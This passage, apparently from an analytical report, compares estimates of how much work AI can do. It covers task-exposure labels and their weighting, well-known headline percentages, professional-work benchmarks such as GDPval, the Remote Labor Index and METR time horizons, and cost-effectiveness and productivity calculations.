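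They also made a version that weights the seven models unequally, with weights chosen so that the combined score follows recorded Claude use as closely as possible. Only 7.6% of the tasks have any recorded use, so this procedure favours whichever model gives the lowest scores. Qwen3 ended up with about half the total weight. The table shows how many millions of workers each version puts in occupations that score above 0.5.

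| Weight on tool-dependent tasks | 2023 labels | 2026 labels with evidence | 2026 labels, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The unadjusted 2026 labels give two and a half times as many exposed workers as the 2023 labels if only direct exposure counts, but a third fewer if tool-dependent tasks count in full. The weight given to tool-dependent tasks therefore determines whether exposure appears to have risen or fallen since 2023.

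At every weight, the 2026 scores with evidence correlate more closely with recorded Claude use than the 2023 scores do (0.63 to 0.70, against 0.51 to 0.64). This is true even of the unadjusted 2026 scores, which the researchers never fitted to Claude data. The ranking of occupations is also fairly stable, as long as tool-dependent tasks get some credit. The adjusted 2026 ranking and the 2023 ranking have a correlation of 0.92 at weights of one half and above, but 0.54 when only direct exposure counts.

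The choice of labels also affects which workers count as exposed. At a weight of one half, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 under the 2023 labels, compared with 0.5% under the adjusted 2026 labels. For the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. A retraining programme that used the adjusted scores to find exposed workers would spend more of its money on people who are already well paid. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unadjusted 2026 labels for describing what AI can do, because the adjusted ones reflect who uses Claude.

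### Raters, time and units

The choice of rater can change the percentage nearly as much as a moderate change in the weight. At weights of 0, one half and 1, GPT-4's ratings put 4%, 28% and 57% of workers above the cut-off, compared with 3%, 19% and 49% for human ratings. At a weight of one half, using GPT-4's ratings instead of human ones adds about 11 million workers, although small differences in the data may account for some of them.

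The seven 2026 models also produced different scores from one another, even with the same instructions and evidence. Their averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.37, so the choice of model alone could nearly double the exposure a researcher reported.

Weighting tasks by time changes the national average less. Mouchel and colleagues roughly estimated each task's share of the working day from O\*NET's surveys of how relevant and frequent the task is. In their unadjusted 2026 labels, the simple average over all tasks is 0.311, and it falls to 0.297 when tasks are weighted by these shares and then averaged over occupations. Individual occupations can change much more, as the massage therapist and the actuary did in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study, but the increases and decreases largely cancel out.

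Counting occupations instead of workers also makes little difference. With the human ratings, 2.3%, 21.6% and 47.3% of occupations have at least half their tasks exposed at the three weights. These figures are close to the shares of workers because, as Eloundou and colleagues found, an occupation's exposure had little to do with how many people worked in it.

Weighting by wages matters more, because exposure rises with pay. With GPT-4's labels and a weight of one half, the average score is 0.18 for the lowest-paid fifth of workers and 0.50 for the highest-paid fifth. Counting each dollar of pay equally, instead of each worker, gives the highest-paid workers more influence and so raises the average.

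In these data, the choice of unit makes a modest difference when researchers report an average. The percentage changes much more with the weight given to tool-dependent tasks and with counting whole occupations above a threshold. Many well-known estimates combine choices of this kind, and some don't make clear which one produced the headline percentage.

### Fractions of jobs added together

In March 2023, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues reached this figure in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023) by working through several steps:

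1. They picked 13 of O\*NET's 39 broad work activities as open to automation, based on what earlier studies considered likely uses of AI. The 13 include getting information, scheduling and doing administrative work.
2. They assumed that AI could do these activities up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point scale of difficulty. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a level 4 task.
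3. They estimated how much of each occupation's workload this covered, giving more weight to important and complex activities. Occupations that involve a lot of outdoor or physical work got zero.
4. They weighted the occupations by employment, which gave 25% of current work in the United States.
5. For other countries, they adjusted for the mix of industries and assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies. This gave 18% of work worldwide.

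The 300 million figure is this share of work converted to full-time jobs. Four workers who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI count as one job, even if all four stay employed. If 300 million is 18% of the total, that implies about 1.7 billion full-time jobs, well below the number of people who work worldwide.

Hatzius and colleagues tested how some of their assumptions affected the American figure. If AI could manage only level 2 tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the share fell from 25% to 14%. If it could manage level 6 tasks, such as analysing the cost of medical care at every American hospital, the share rose only to 27%. Allowing AI to work with robots on physical tasks raised the share to 35%. Greater ability probably adds so little because the first step limits AI to a third of the activities, however capable it becomes. They did not publish a test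 of a longer list of activities.

For readers interested in jobs, the most important step is converting the share of work AI could do into a share of jobs. Hatzius and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the work and help workers in jobs where it could do 10% to 49%. Under these assumptions, AI would replace 7% of American workers, help 63%, and have little effect on the other 30%. The 25% estimate comes from the same calculation, but it is a share of work, not of jobs.

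In *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, also counted work rather than jobs. They estimated that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up 57% of American working hours. They divided about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, worked out which abilities each activity needs and how well a person has to perform it, and compared these requirements with what machines can do.

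| Type of work | Share of hours | Hours machines could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no physical abilities | 65% | 44% |
| Needs physical abilities | 35% | 13% |
| All work | 100% | 57% |

The definition of existing technology probably affects the 57% figure most. Yee and colleagues include machines demonstrated only in a laboratory, and they do not publish a figure without them. They also use "agents" for any machine that does non-physical work and "robots" for any machine that does physical work, whether or not it uses AI. Without robots, the share falls to 44%, and some of that is work ordinary software can do. The 57% is based on the more cautious of the expert opinions they collected, and the less cautious ones give 65%.

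Mouchel and colleagues also arrived at 57%, but the match is a coincidence. Their figure is the share of workers in occupations that score above 0.5 when software that doesn't exist yet counts in full. A worker in one of those occupations might spend most of the week on tasks that AI can't speed up at all.

Yee and colleagues do convert their hours into occupations, and estimate that about 40% of American jobs are in occupations where machines could do most of the work. Occupations where software would do it, such as accountants, software developers and lawyers, make up 30 of those 40 percentage points. Most of the rest are occupations where robots would do it, such as welders and cooks. They write that the 57% "is not a forecast of job losses" and that adoption may take decades.

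### Where the line falls

The 40% of jobs that news reports attribute to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) comes from *Gen-AI*, a study by IMF staff (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024). According to IMF slides on the research, about 40% of workers worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, are in "high-exposure occupations". The researchers used Felten, Raj and Seamans's scores, which reflect how relevant AI is to the abilities an occupation needs, and set the cutoff for high exposure at the median score.

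Because the cutoff for high exposure is the median, about half of occupations count as highly exposed however capable AI is. The 40% and 60% figures therefore reflect how workers are spread across occupations, and in particular that rich countries have more people in office and professional work. They don't measure how much of that work AI could do. If the researchers had set the cutoff at the top quarter of occupations, both figures would have been lower under the same assumptions about AI.

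The IMF's 40% includes both occupations that AI might help and those where it might replace people, and its researchers added a second score to separate the two. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) developed the score in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, using data on workers in the United States, Britain and four emerging economies. It covers factors such as how serious a mistake would be, how much freedom workers have to make decisions, and how much training the job takes. Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed, but laws and social norms protect judges, so AI is more likely to help judges and more likely to displace clerks.

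Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) offers an unusually clear view of what a cut-off does, because it gives the whole distribution. The group, which is based at the University of Pennsylvania, used a second set of labels from Eloundou and colleagues. These sort tasks into five categories according to how much of the task AI could complete at high quality, and they do not ask about time saved. By the group's estimate, AI could do:

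- some of the work in about 71% of American jobs
- at least half of the work in 42%
- at least 90% of the work in more than a quarter
- all of the work, without significant human oversight, in about 1%.

Raising the threshold for counting a job as automated from 90% to 100% of its work cuts the estimate from more than a quarter of jobs to one in a hundred. The estimate therefore depends most on whether a job counts as automated when a person still does or checks the last few per cent. This distinction may matter little to a firm that can combine the remaining work of ten such jobs into one, but it may be decisive for a firm that legally needs a person to sign each document.

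It is hard to see how more than a quarter of all workers could have jobs at 90% or above when AI could do an average of 75.5% of the work in office and administrative support, the most exposed of the 22 occupation groups. The figures are easier to reconcile if they describe shares of all work, with each job's tasks spread across the five categories. In that case, AI could do 90% to 99% of a quarter of the tasks, and we could conclude much less about whole jobs.

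The economist Daron Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model used the same set of labels to estimate the share of the economy that AI could affect. Acemoglu estimated 20% in 2024, and the Penn Wharton group later got 40%.

| How much of the task AI could do | Acemoglu's weight | Penn Wharton's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 90% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
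| All | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of the economy exposed** | **20%** | **40%** |

Eloundou and colleagues had scored the five categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to compare them with other measures. According to the group, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages of the task. He wanted to count tasks of which AI could do more than half, so he left out the middle category, scored 0.5. But AI could do up to 90% of a task in that category. Including it is probably the main reason for the higher estimate, and the larger weight for the next category adds the rest. If the first partial category also gets a weight of 0.25, the share rises to 48%.

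The group's reading seems better here because it follows the original definitions of the categories. But its weights of 0.7 and 0.95 are only the midpoints of wide ranges, and nobody measured where a typical task falls between 50% and 90%.

### How much credit unbuilt software deserves

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the weight on tool-dependent tasks, because the weight expresses how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. They are right that data cannot settle which question to ask, but once someone has chosen a question, evidence can make some weights more reasonable than others.

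The best reason for a high weight is that people do build the missing software. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4 alone didn't know what time it was, but that "it's easy enough to give it a watch". They described two existing products. Casetext added search and summaries to an LLM so that lawyers could do research with fewer factual errors, and GitHub Copilot suggested code that programmers could accept or reject. They also expected LLMs to help write such software, which would make it cheaper. Their weight of one half allowed for the cost of that software, not a 50% chance that it would work.

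Later use of Claude gives this argument some support. Mouchel and colleagues' breakdown implies that about 19% of the tasks GPT-4 labelled directly exposed had meaningful recorded Claude use, compared with about 15% of those it labelled tool-dependent. Taken literally, that ratio would justify a weight of around 0.8 for tool-dependent tasks. It is a rough guide at best, because people may use Claude for a small part of a task without saving half the time.

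The same researchers' new labels show why a weight of 1 would have been too high. They compared the adjusted 2026 scores with the 7,641 task entries that GPT-4 had labeled tool-dependent.

| 2026 label | Share of the tool-dependent tasks from 2023 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure | 18% | Analysing competitors' prices; preparing legal briefs |
| Still tool-dependent | 41% | |
| No exposure | 41% | Presenting cases to juries; negotiating bargaining agreements; checking construction work on site |

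For many of the tasks in the last row, the newer models found no record that anyone had built suitable software, and some need a person in the room. Counting these tasks in full would have treated a lawyer's speech to a jury as work that AI could do in half the time. But the new labels are also judgements by models, and the adjusted scores lean towards caution. About 12% of the tasks moved to "no exposure" had recorded Claude use.

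A low weight therefore suits questions about the present, such as which workers might need help this year. For someone willing to assume that the software will become available, a high weight suits questions about the next decade, such as which skills a college should teach.

Combining a weight of one half with a cut-off can hide the uncertainty the weight was meant to represent. Suppose the weight means a 50% chance that someone builds the software for each of the clerk's four tool-dependent tasks. The clerk's score passes 0.5 only if all four tasks get software. If one product would handle all four, the chance of that is 50%. If each needs a separate product and the products' chances are independent, it is 1 in 16, or about 6%. The usual method gives the clerk a score of 0.4 in both cases and counts the occupation as not exposed.

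### What software agents change

Agents reduce the number of tasks that the argument about the weight applies to. With the clerk's own login, an agent could look up payment histories and match invoices to orders. Together with the contract summaries, which current chatbots can already write, that would move three of the four tool-dependent tasks to direct exposure. Reading figures from scanned receipts would remain in the separate category for images. The clerk's score would become

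0.5 + 0.1 × w

which is above 0.5 for any weight greater than zero.

The same effect appears in the national figures. With the 2023 labels, raising the weight from 0 to 1 multiplied the number of workers above the cut-off by more than 13. With the unadjusted 2026 labels, it multiplies the number by 3.5, from 13.9 million (about 11% of workers) to 48.7 million (about 37%). The range is still wide, but its lower end is now based on what a general-purpose agent could do without custom software.

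The 2026 rubric still labels a task tool-dependent if it needs reliable connections to private databases, monitoring over long periods, or regulatory compliance checks. The obstacle in these tasks is often access. An agent may be able to do the reasoning but lack permission to see a customer's record. Better models will not remove that obstacle unless employers also give the models access to their systems.

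The 2026 figures may also be too low. The seven models used as raters are fairly small, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and they were rating what much larger systems can do. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the ratings conservative. Their news collection comes mostly from business and technology outlets, which write far more about offices than about building sites or kitchens. For a manual job, a score near zero may mean only that the collection held no report of AI doing the work.

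## Doing a task to a professional standard

Raters assign exposure scores to tasks without testing AI systems on them. Since 2025, several research groups have run such tests, mostly with work that professionals had already completed.

These tests measure something different from exposure. Suppose a lawyer needs six hours to write a memo. Starting from an LLM's draft, the lawyer finishes in three, mostly spent correcting citations and rewriting the argument. The memo passes the time-halving test that Eloundou and colleagues used, but no client would have accepted the draft, so AI helped with the task but didn't perform it. AI can perform the task only if its draft is good enough to hand over. Even then, it may save little time. If the draft was fine but the lawyer needed four hours to confirm that, the memo would fail the time-halving test.

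### Three tests of finished work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested AI on work from 44 occupations, including film editors and real estate agents. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each sector picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a written request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck.

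For 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) test AI on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different centre stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advert for a tree-care company. The projects took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client"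 would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI can finish. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length refers to how long the task takes a skilled person, and the AI itself is often several times faster. METR pays people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, and a program checks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

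p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × ln t)))

The fit gives *a* and *b*. The chance of success is 50% when *a* equals *b* × ln *t*, so the 50% time horizon is e^(a/b). An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half of METR's two-hour tasks, a larger share of its shorter tasks and a smaller share of its longer ones.

### How the scores have changed

| Test | What the score measures | First result | Latest result |
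|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Share of products that experts rated at least as good as the professional's | 47.6% | About 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects done to a standard a client would accept | 2.5% | 15.8% |
| METR time horizon | Length of task that AI completes half the time | About 50 minutes | About a working week |

Each figure is for the best AI system tested at the time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored the 47.6% on GDPval, and several models passed 50% in the benchmark's updated results. Comparable figures for the newest models are harder to find. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs its own version of GDPval but publishes Elo ratings, which rank models against one another and don't measure how often a model matches a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that small means graders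 would prefer the leader about 51% of the time.

The Remote Labor Index figures imply that the best agent went from completing 6 of the 240 projects to 38, or 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes the 15.8% to Claude Fable 5, which did about twice as well as the next model, Opus 4.8. A figure of 16.1% also circulates, but according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it covers only the 218 projects that evaluators could judge before the US government restricted access to the model.

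A better setup probably accounts for part of the increase. The newer agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until the first had fixed it. A firm could use the same setup, so the higher figure is still a fair measure of what AI can do, but it doesn't show how much the models alone improved.

METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published new results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models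 such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These two figures are consistent, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about five and a half doublings, or one every 3.6 months over the 20 months between METR's first paper and its November 2026 results.

The exact horizon is less certain than the trend. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler's blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than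 10% in every variation tested.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

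METR's new results cover some tasks that a program can't check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities AI needs for research on AI are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

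### Why the first results disagreed

In test results available in autumn 2025, AI matched professionals on nearly half of tasks in one test and could do 2.5% of projects in another. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributed the difference to the content and context of the tasks.

The content of the tasks probably matters most. GDPval's products are largely documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many Remote Labor Index projects need 3D modelling, video editing, architectural drawing or sound production. For these, an agent has to operate specialised software and judge the result by eye or ear, and the Center for AI Safety considers such computer use one of the weakest skills of current agents. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

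GDPval's requests also contain the full context, such as where to find a number in the reference files and how to lay out the result. At work, people often have to find out what the task is before they start. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Later results contradict another possible explanation for the gap, the length of the projects. If a project consisted of five independent parts, and AI had a 47.6% chance of getting each one right, it would get the whole project right only 2.4% of the time, which is close to the actual 2.5%. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as the hours a human needs rise, and longer projects presumably have more parts. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks that take less than two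 hours and got steadily worse on longer ones.

GDPval's expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, while Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations for the Remote Labor Index, reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators. Chance alone could produce the higher figure, because almost every project failed at launch, and two evaluators who each failed 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Automated graders are a poor substitute for either group. The Center for AI Safety built one that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, though human evaluators had passed 6.25% of them.

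A further difference is how each test treats serious errors. On GDPval, a product that is slightly plainer than the professional's counts as a loss, and so does one that recommends fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts sort GPT-5's losses by severity:

- The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could have used the product.
- About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.
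- In 23% of ratings, the expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version.

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost about 61 of every 100 comparisons. If the ratings apply to all those losses, about 18 of its 100 products were unfit for use, including about two that were catastrophic. GPT-5 could then score 39% for matching a professional or about 82% for producing something usable. The Remote Labor Index is closer to the usability standard in one respect, because a somewhat weaker version can pass if a client would accept it, so a stricter definition of success doesn't explain the index's lower scores.

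METR uses yet another standard, in which a program decides whether the agent succeeded. METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead. Time horizons also appear shorter in company data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of horizons at 80% success with what OpenAI and Google had measured on their own internal work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from the estimates themselves, which were extrapolated from models' general scores to METR's scale rather than measured by METR.

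### Work outside the tests

All three tests leave out physical work, so they provide no evidence about roofers, cleaners or most of a nurse's work. They also leave out much office work. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on communication between people, proprietary software, personal information or extensive tacit knowledge. For a billing clerk, this would rule out phoning customers and probably checking their accounts in the company's own system.

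Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They ended up with 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. They also left out back-end software development, which evaluators could not easily assess on their platform. AI agents are good at programming, so the automation rate might have been higher if they had included it. The index also covers only freelance projects, which a client has already defined well enough to give to a stranger.

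METR's tasks come from a narrower range of occupations. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. The time horizons grew at similar rates but differed in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A time horizon of one working week on software tasks therefore doesn't imply the same horizon in accounting.

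*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) covers more occupations. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's output on more than 6,000 tasks based on O\*NET. AI improved gradually across many kinds of task, and the researchers found little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. But this study too was limited to tasks that an LLM can do in text.

Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could automate digital professions end to end, because the benchmark tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Low scores would not rule out automation, since a firm may be able to define its tasks more clearly to suit the AI.

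### What a score of 80% means for working time

Suppose AI succeeds at 80% of a firm's tasks. The firm can't hand over 80% of the work unless someone knows which 80%. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens when an expert checks every AI product and redoes the unsatisfactory ones from scratch. The average time per task is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time to review its product, *w* is the share of products that pass, and *H* is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On GDPval, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the experts, so *M* was about 4.5 minutes. With its win rate of 39%,

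T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The expert saves 44 minutes, or 11%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would make the expert slower. With these times, AI saves time only if its success rate is above about 28%. To pass the exposure test, it has to halve the time, which takes a success rate of about 78%.

At 80%, the result depends on what the firm does about the other 20%.

| Approach when 80% of products pass | Average minutes per task | Time saved |
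|---|---|---|
| Check everything, redo failures | 194 | 52% |
| Check everything, repair failures in half the time | 154 | 62% |
| Check everything in 30 minutes each, redo failures | 115 | 71% |
| Know in advance which tasks will fail, and check nothing | 84 | 79% |

The first row may be too pessimistic. The 109 minutes is how long graders took with a task they had never seen, and a manager who knows the project might need far less. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time someone would spend reviewing a professional's work. But the calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure, and a checker who misses some will save time by passing bad work.

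The last row is the only one that comes close to 80%. Whether a firm can achieve it depends on how predictable the failures are. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that does similar tasks repeatedly could learn which third to hand over, but it would still have to check the work every time on the mixed third.

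The same pattern makes retrying less useful than it looks. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that the work would go 1.39 times as fast if the expert kept asking GPT-5 for new versions until one passed, compared with 1.12 times after a single try. This assumes each attempt has the same 39% chance of passing. If the model always fails at some tasks, the expert could reject version after version and then have to do the work anyway.

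An AI that scores 80% may also cover less than 80% of the working hours if it succeeds mainly at short tasks, just as the massage therapist's exposed tasks take up only a small part of the day. GDPval's results make this plausible for documents and spreadsheets, but the Remote Labor Index shows no sign of it in freelance projects.

Skipping the checks would save almost all of the expert's time, but the rare serious errors would then reach the client. An expert's work on a GDPval task costs $361 on average, against less than a dollar for GPT-5. If about 1.8% of GPT-5's products are catastrophic, skipping the checks saves no money once such an error costs more than about $20,000 on average, even if the merely bad products cost nothing. Patwardhan and colleagues' examples of catastrophic errors include insulting a customer, which would usually cost less than that, and giving a wrong diagnosis,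 which could cost far more.

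## Technically possible and cheaper than a person

However good AI's work is, a firm gains little by using it if a person would do the same work for less. Some researchers therefore estimate a cost-effective share, which is the part of technically feasible work that AI would do more cheaply than people. They usually measure it in pay:

cost-effective share = pay for tasks AI could do more cheaply / pay for all tasks AI could do

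Suppose AI could technically do tasks that make up 10% of a firm's wage bill. If 23% of that 10% is cost-effective to automate, the firm would save money by automating tasks worth 2.3% of the bill.

### Costing a vision system task by task

The best-known estimate covers computer vision, AI that interprets images. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, chose computer vision because researchers already had good models of what such systems cost. They searched O\*NET by hand and found 414 tasks in American non-farm businesses that a camera and software might take over, such as checking that a tray holds all the required items.

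For each task, they costed a system as accurate as the worst worker an employer would still keep. They surveyed people who knew the occupations and asked what error rate would make an employer give the work to someone else. The answers implied an average required accuracy of 92%. The system's cost then had three parts:

- **Engineering.** Building a system costs $1,765,000 and maintaining it costs $242,840 a year, whatever the task. Both figures come from one case study of a forecasting project, which did not involve vision.
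- **Data and training.** The system learns from labelled images, which cost up to $31.25 each, and needs regular retraining. The number of images rises steeply with the accuracy required.
- **Running.** Computing time costs about 40 cents an hour.

They added these costs over five years and compared the total with five years of pay and benefits for the people doing the task.

### The break-even point for two bakeries

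Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a small bakery, where checking ingredients for spoilage takes up about 6% of a baker's job. A baker earns $48,000 a year, and their model multiplies wages by about 1.45 to include benefits. The labour cost of the task is therefore

$48,000 × 1.45 × 0.06 = about $4,200 per baker per year

The table applies their engineering and running costs to a bakery with five bakers and to an invented one with 500. It discounts later years by 5% a year, as they do.

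| Over five years | 5 bakers | 500 bakers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for checking ingredients | $95,000 | $9.5 million |
| Building and maintaining the system | $2.87 million | $2.87 million |
| Running the system | $800 | $78,000 |
| Left over to pay for data and training | None | About $6.5 million |

The small bakery would lose money even if the data were free. The large one would save money if data and training cost less than about $6.5 million. A bakery would break even at about 150 bakers, before any spending on data. Svanberg and colleagues assume that a business with one site spreads its staff over about ten occupations, so a firm with 150 bakers would have around 1,500 employees.

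Few firms are that large, which is why so little of the work is cheaper to automate. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American non-farm businesses. Firms would save money by automating tasks that make up 23% of that amount, or 0.4% of all pay. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

Svanberg and colleagues then changed their assumptions.

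| Assumption | Share of vision pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 23% |
| The system creates twice as much value as the worker | 30% |
| The most favourable change to any single cost | 33% |
| Free data and computing, and a small engineering team | 49% |
| One system does the task for the whole economy | 88% |

The last row differs so much because a single developer spreads the fixed costs over every employer. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen quickly, because firms may not share their data, a system trained to find broken bones may not recognise cancers, and someone has to sell the service to thousands of businesses. Their cost model had no data above 95% accuracy, so they had to extrapolate for the roughly 40% of tasks that need more than that.

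Their calculation treats automation as all or nothing. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, instead lets each firm choose how accurate a system to buy and leave the rest of the task to people. Going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy, so the cheapest choice is often to automate only part of a task. The paper estimates that about 11% of vision work, measured by pay, was worth automating for individual firms, with most of the saving coming from partial automation. The method and the data both changed, so the drop from 23% to 11% doesn't mean that vision systems became less attractive.

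### From exposed tasks to a productivity gain

Daron Acemoglu used the 23% to estimate how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which Acemoglu circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, relies on Hulten's theorem. This result says that, for small changes, an economy's productivity gain equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation has four steps:

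1. AI could do or substantially help with tasks that make up about 20% of the economy, according to labels by Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Only 23% of that work is worth automating, according to Svanberg and colleagues, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. Two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support, suggest an average saving of 27% on labour. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.
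4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the whole ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

The first draft, whose abstract Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted, put the gain at 0.71%.

The formula multiplies its factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The evidence supports a wider range of values for some factors than for others.

| Change | Calculation | Gain over ten years |
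|---|---|---|
| None | 20% × 23% × 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model's share of the economy exposed | 40% × 23% × 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Average saving doubles | 20% × 23% × 28.8% | 1.3% |
| Free data and computing | 20% × 49% × 14.4% | 1.4% |
| One system serves the whole economy | 20% × 88% × 14.4% | 2.5% |
| 40% exposed, one system for all, saving doubles | 40% × 88% × 28.8% | 10% |

Changing the cost-effective share alone can raise the result from 0.66% to 2.5%, a larger effect than any other input has. The higher figures are probably overestimates, because a task that has only just become worth automating saves the firm almost nothing, so the average saving should fall as the share rises. Hulten's theorem is also less accurate for changes as large as the one in the last row.

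### Replies to Acemoglu

The 23% and the 27% describe different kinds of AI. The 23% is for vision systems that each firm builds for itself, while the 27% comes from a writing experiment in which people used ChatGPT, which their employers did not have to build. If a firm can get the 27% saving from a subscription, the task has already passed the cost test, so multiplying by 23% discounts the saving for a development cost the firm doesn't pay. This seems to be the most serious problem with the calculation. Svanberg and colleagues noted that language models carry over to new contexts better than vision models do, although they expected many firms to need customised versions.

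Prices also fall, and Svanberg and colleagues calculated their share at the costs of the time, whereas Acemoglu's estimate covers a decade. In the Svanberg team's simulation, tasks accounting for half of vision pay would be worth automating by 2026 if system costs fell by 50% a year. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

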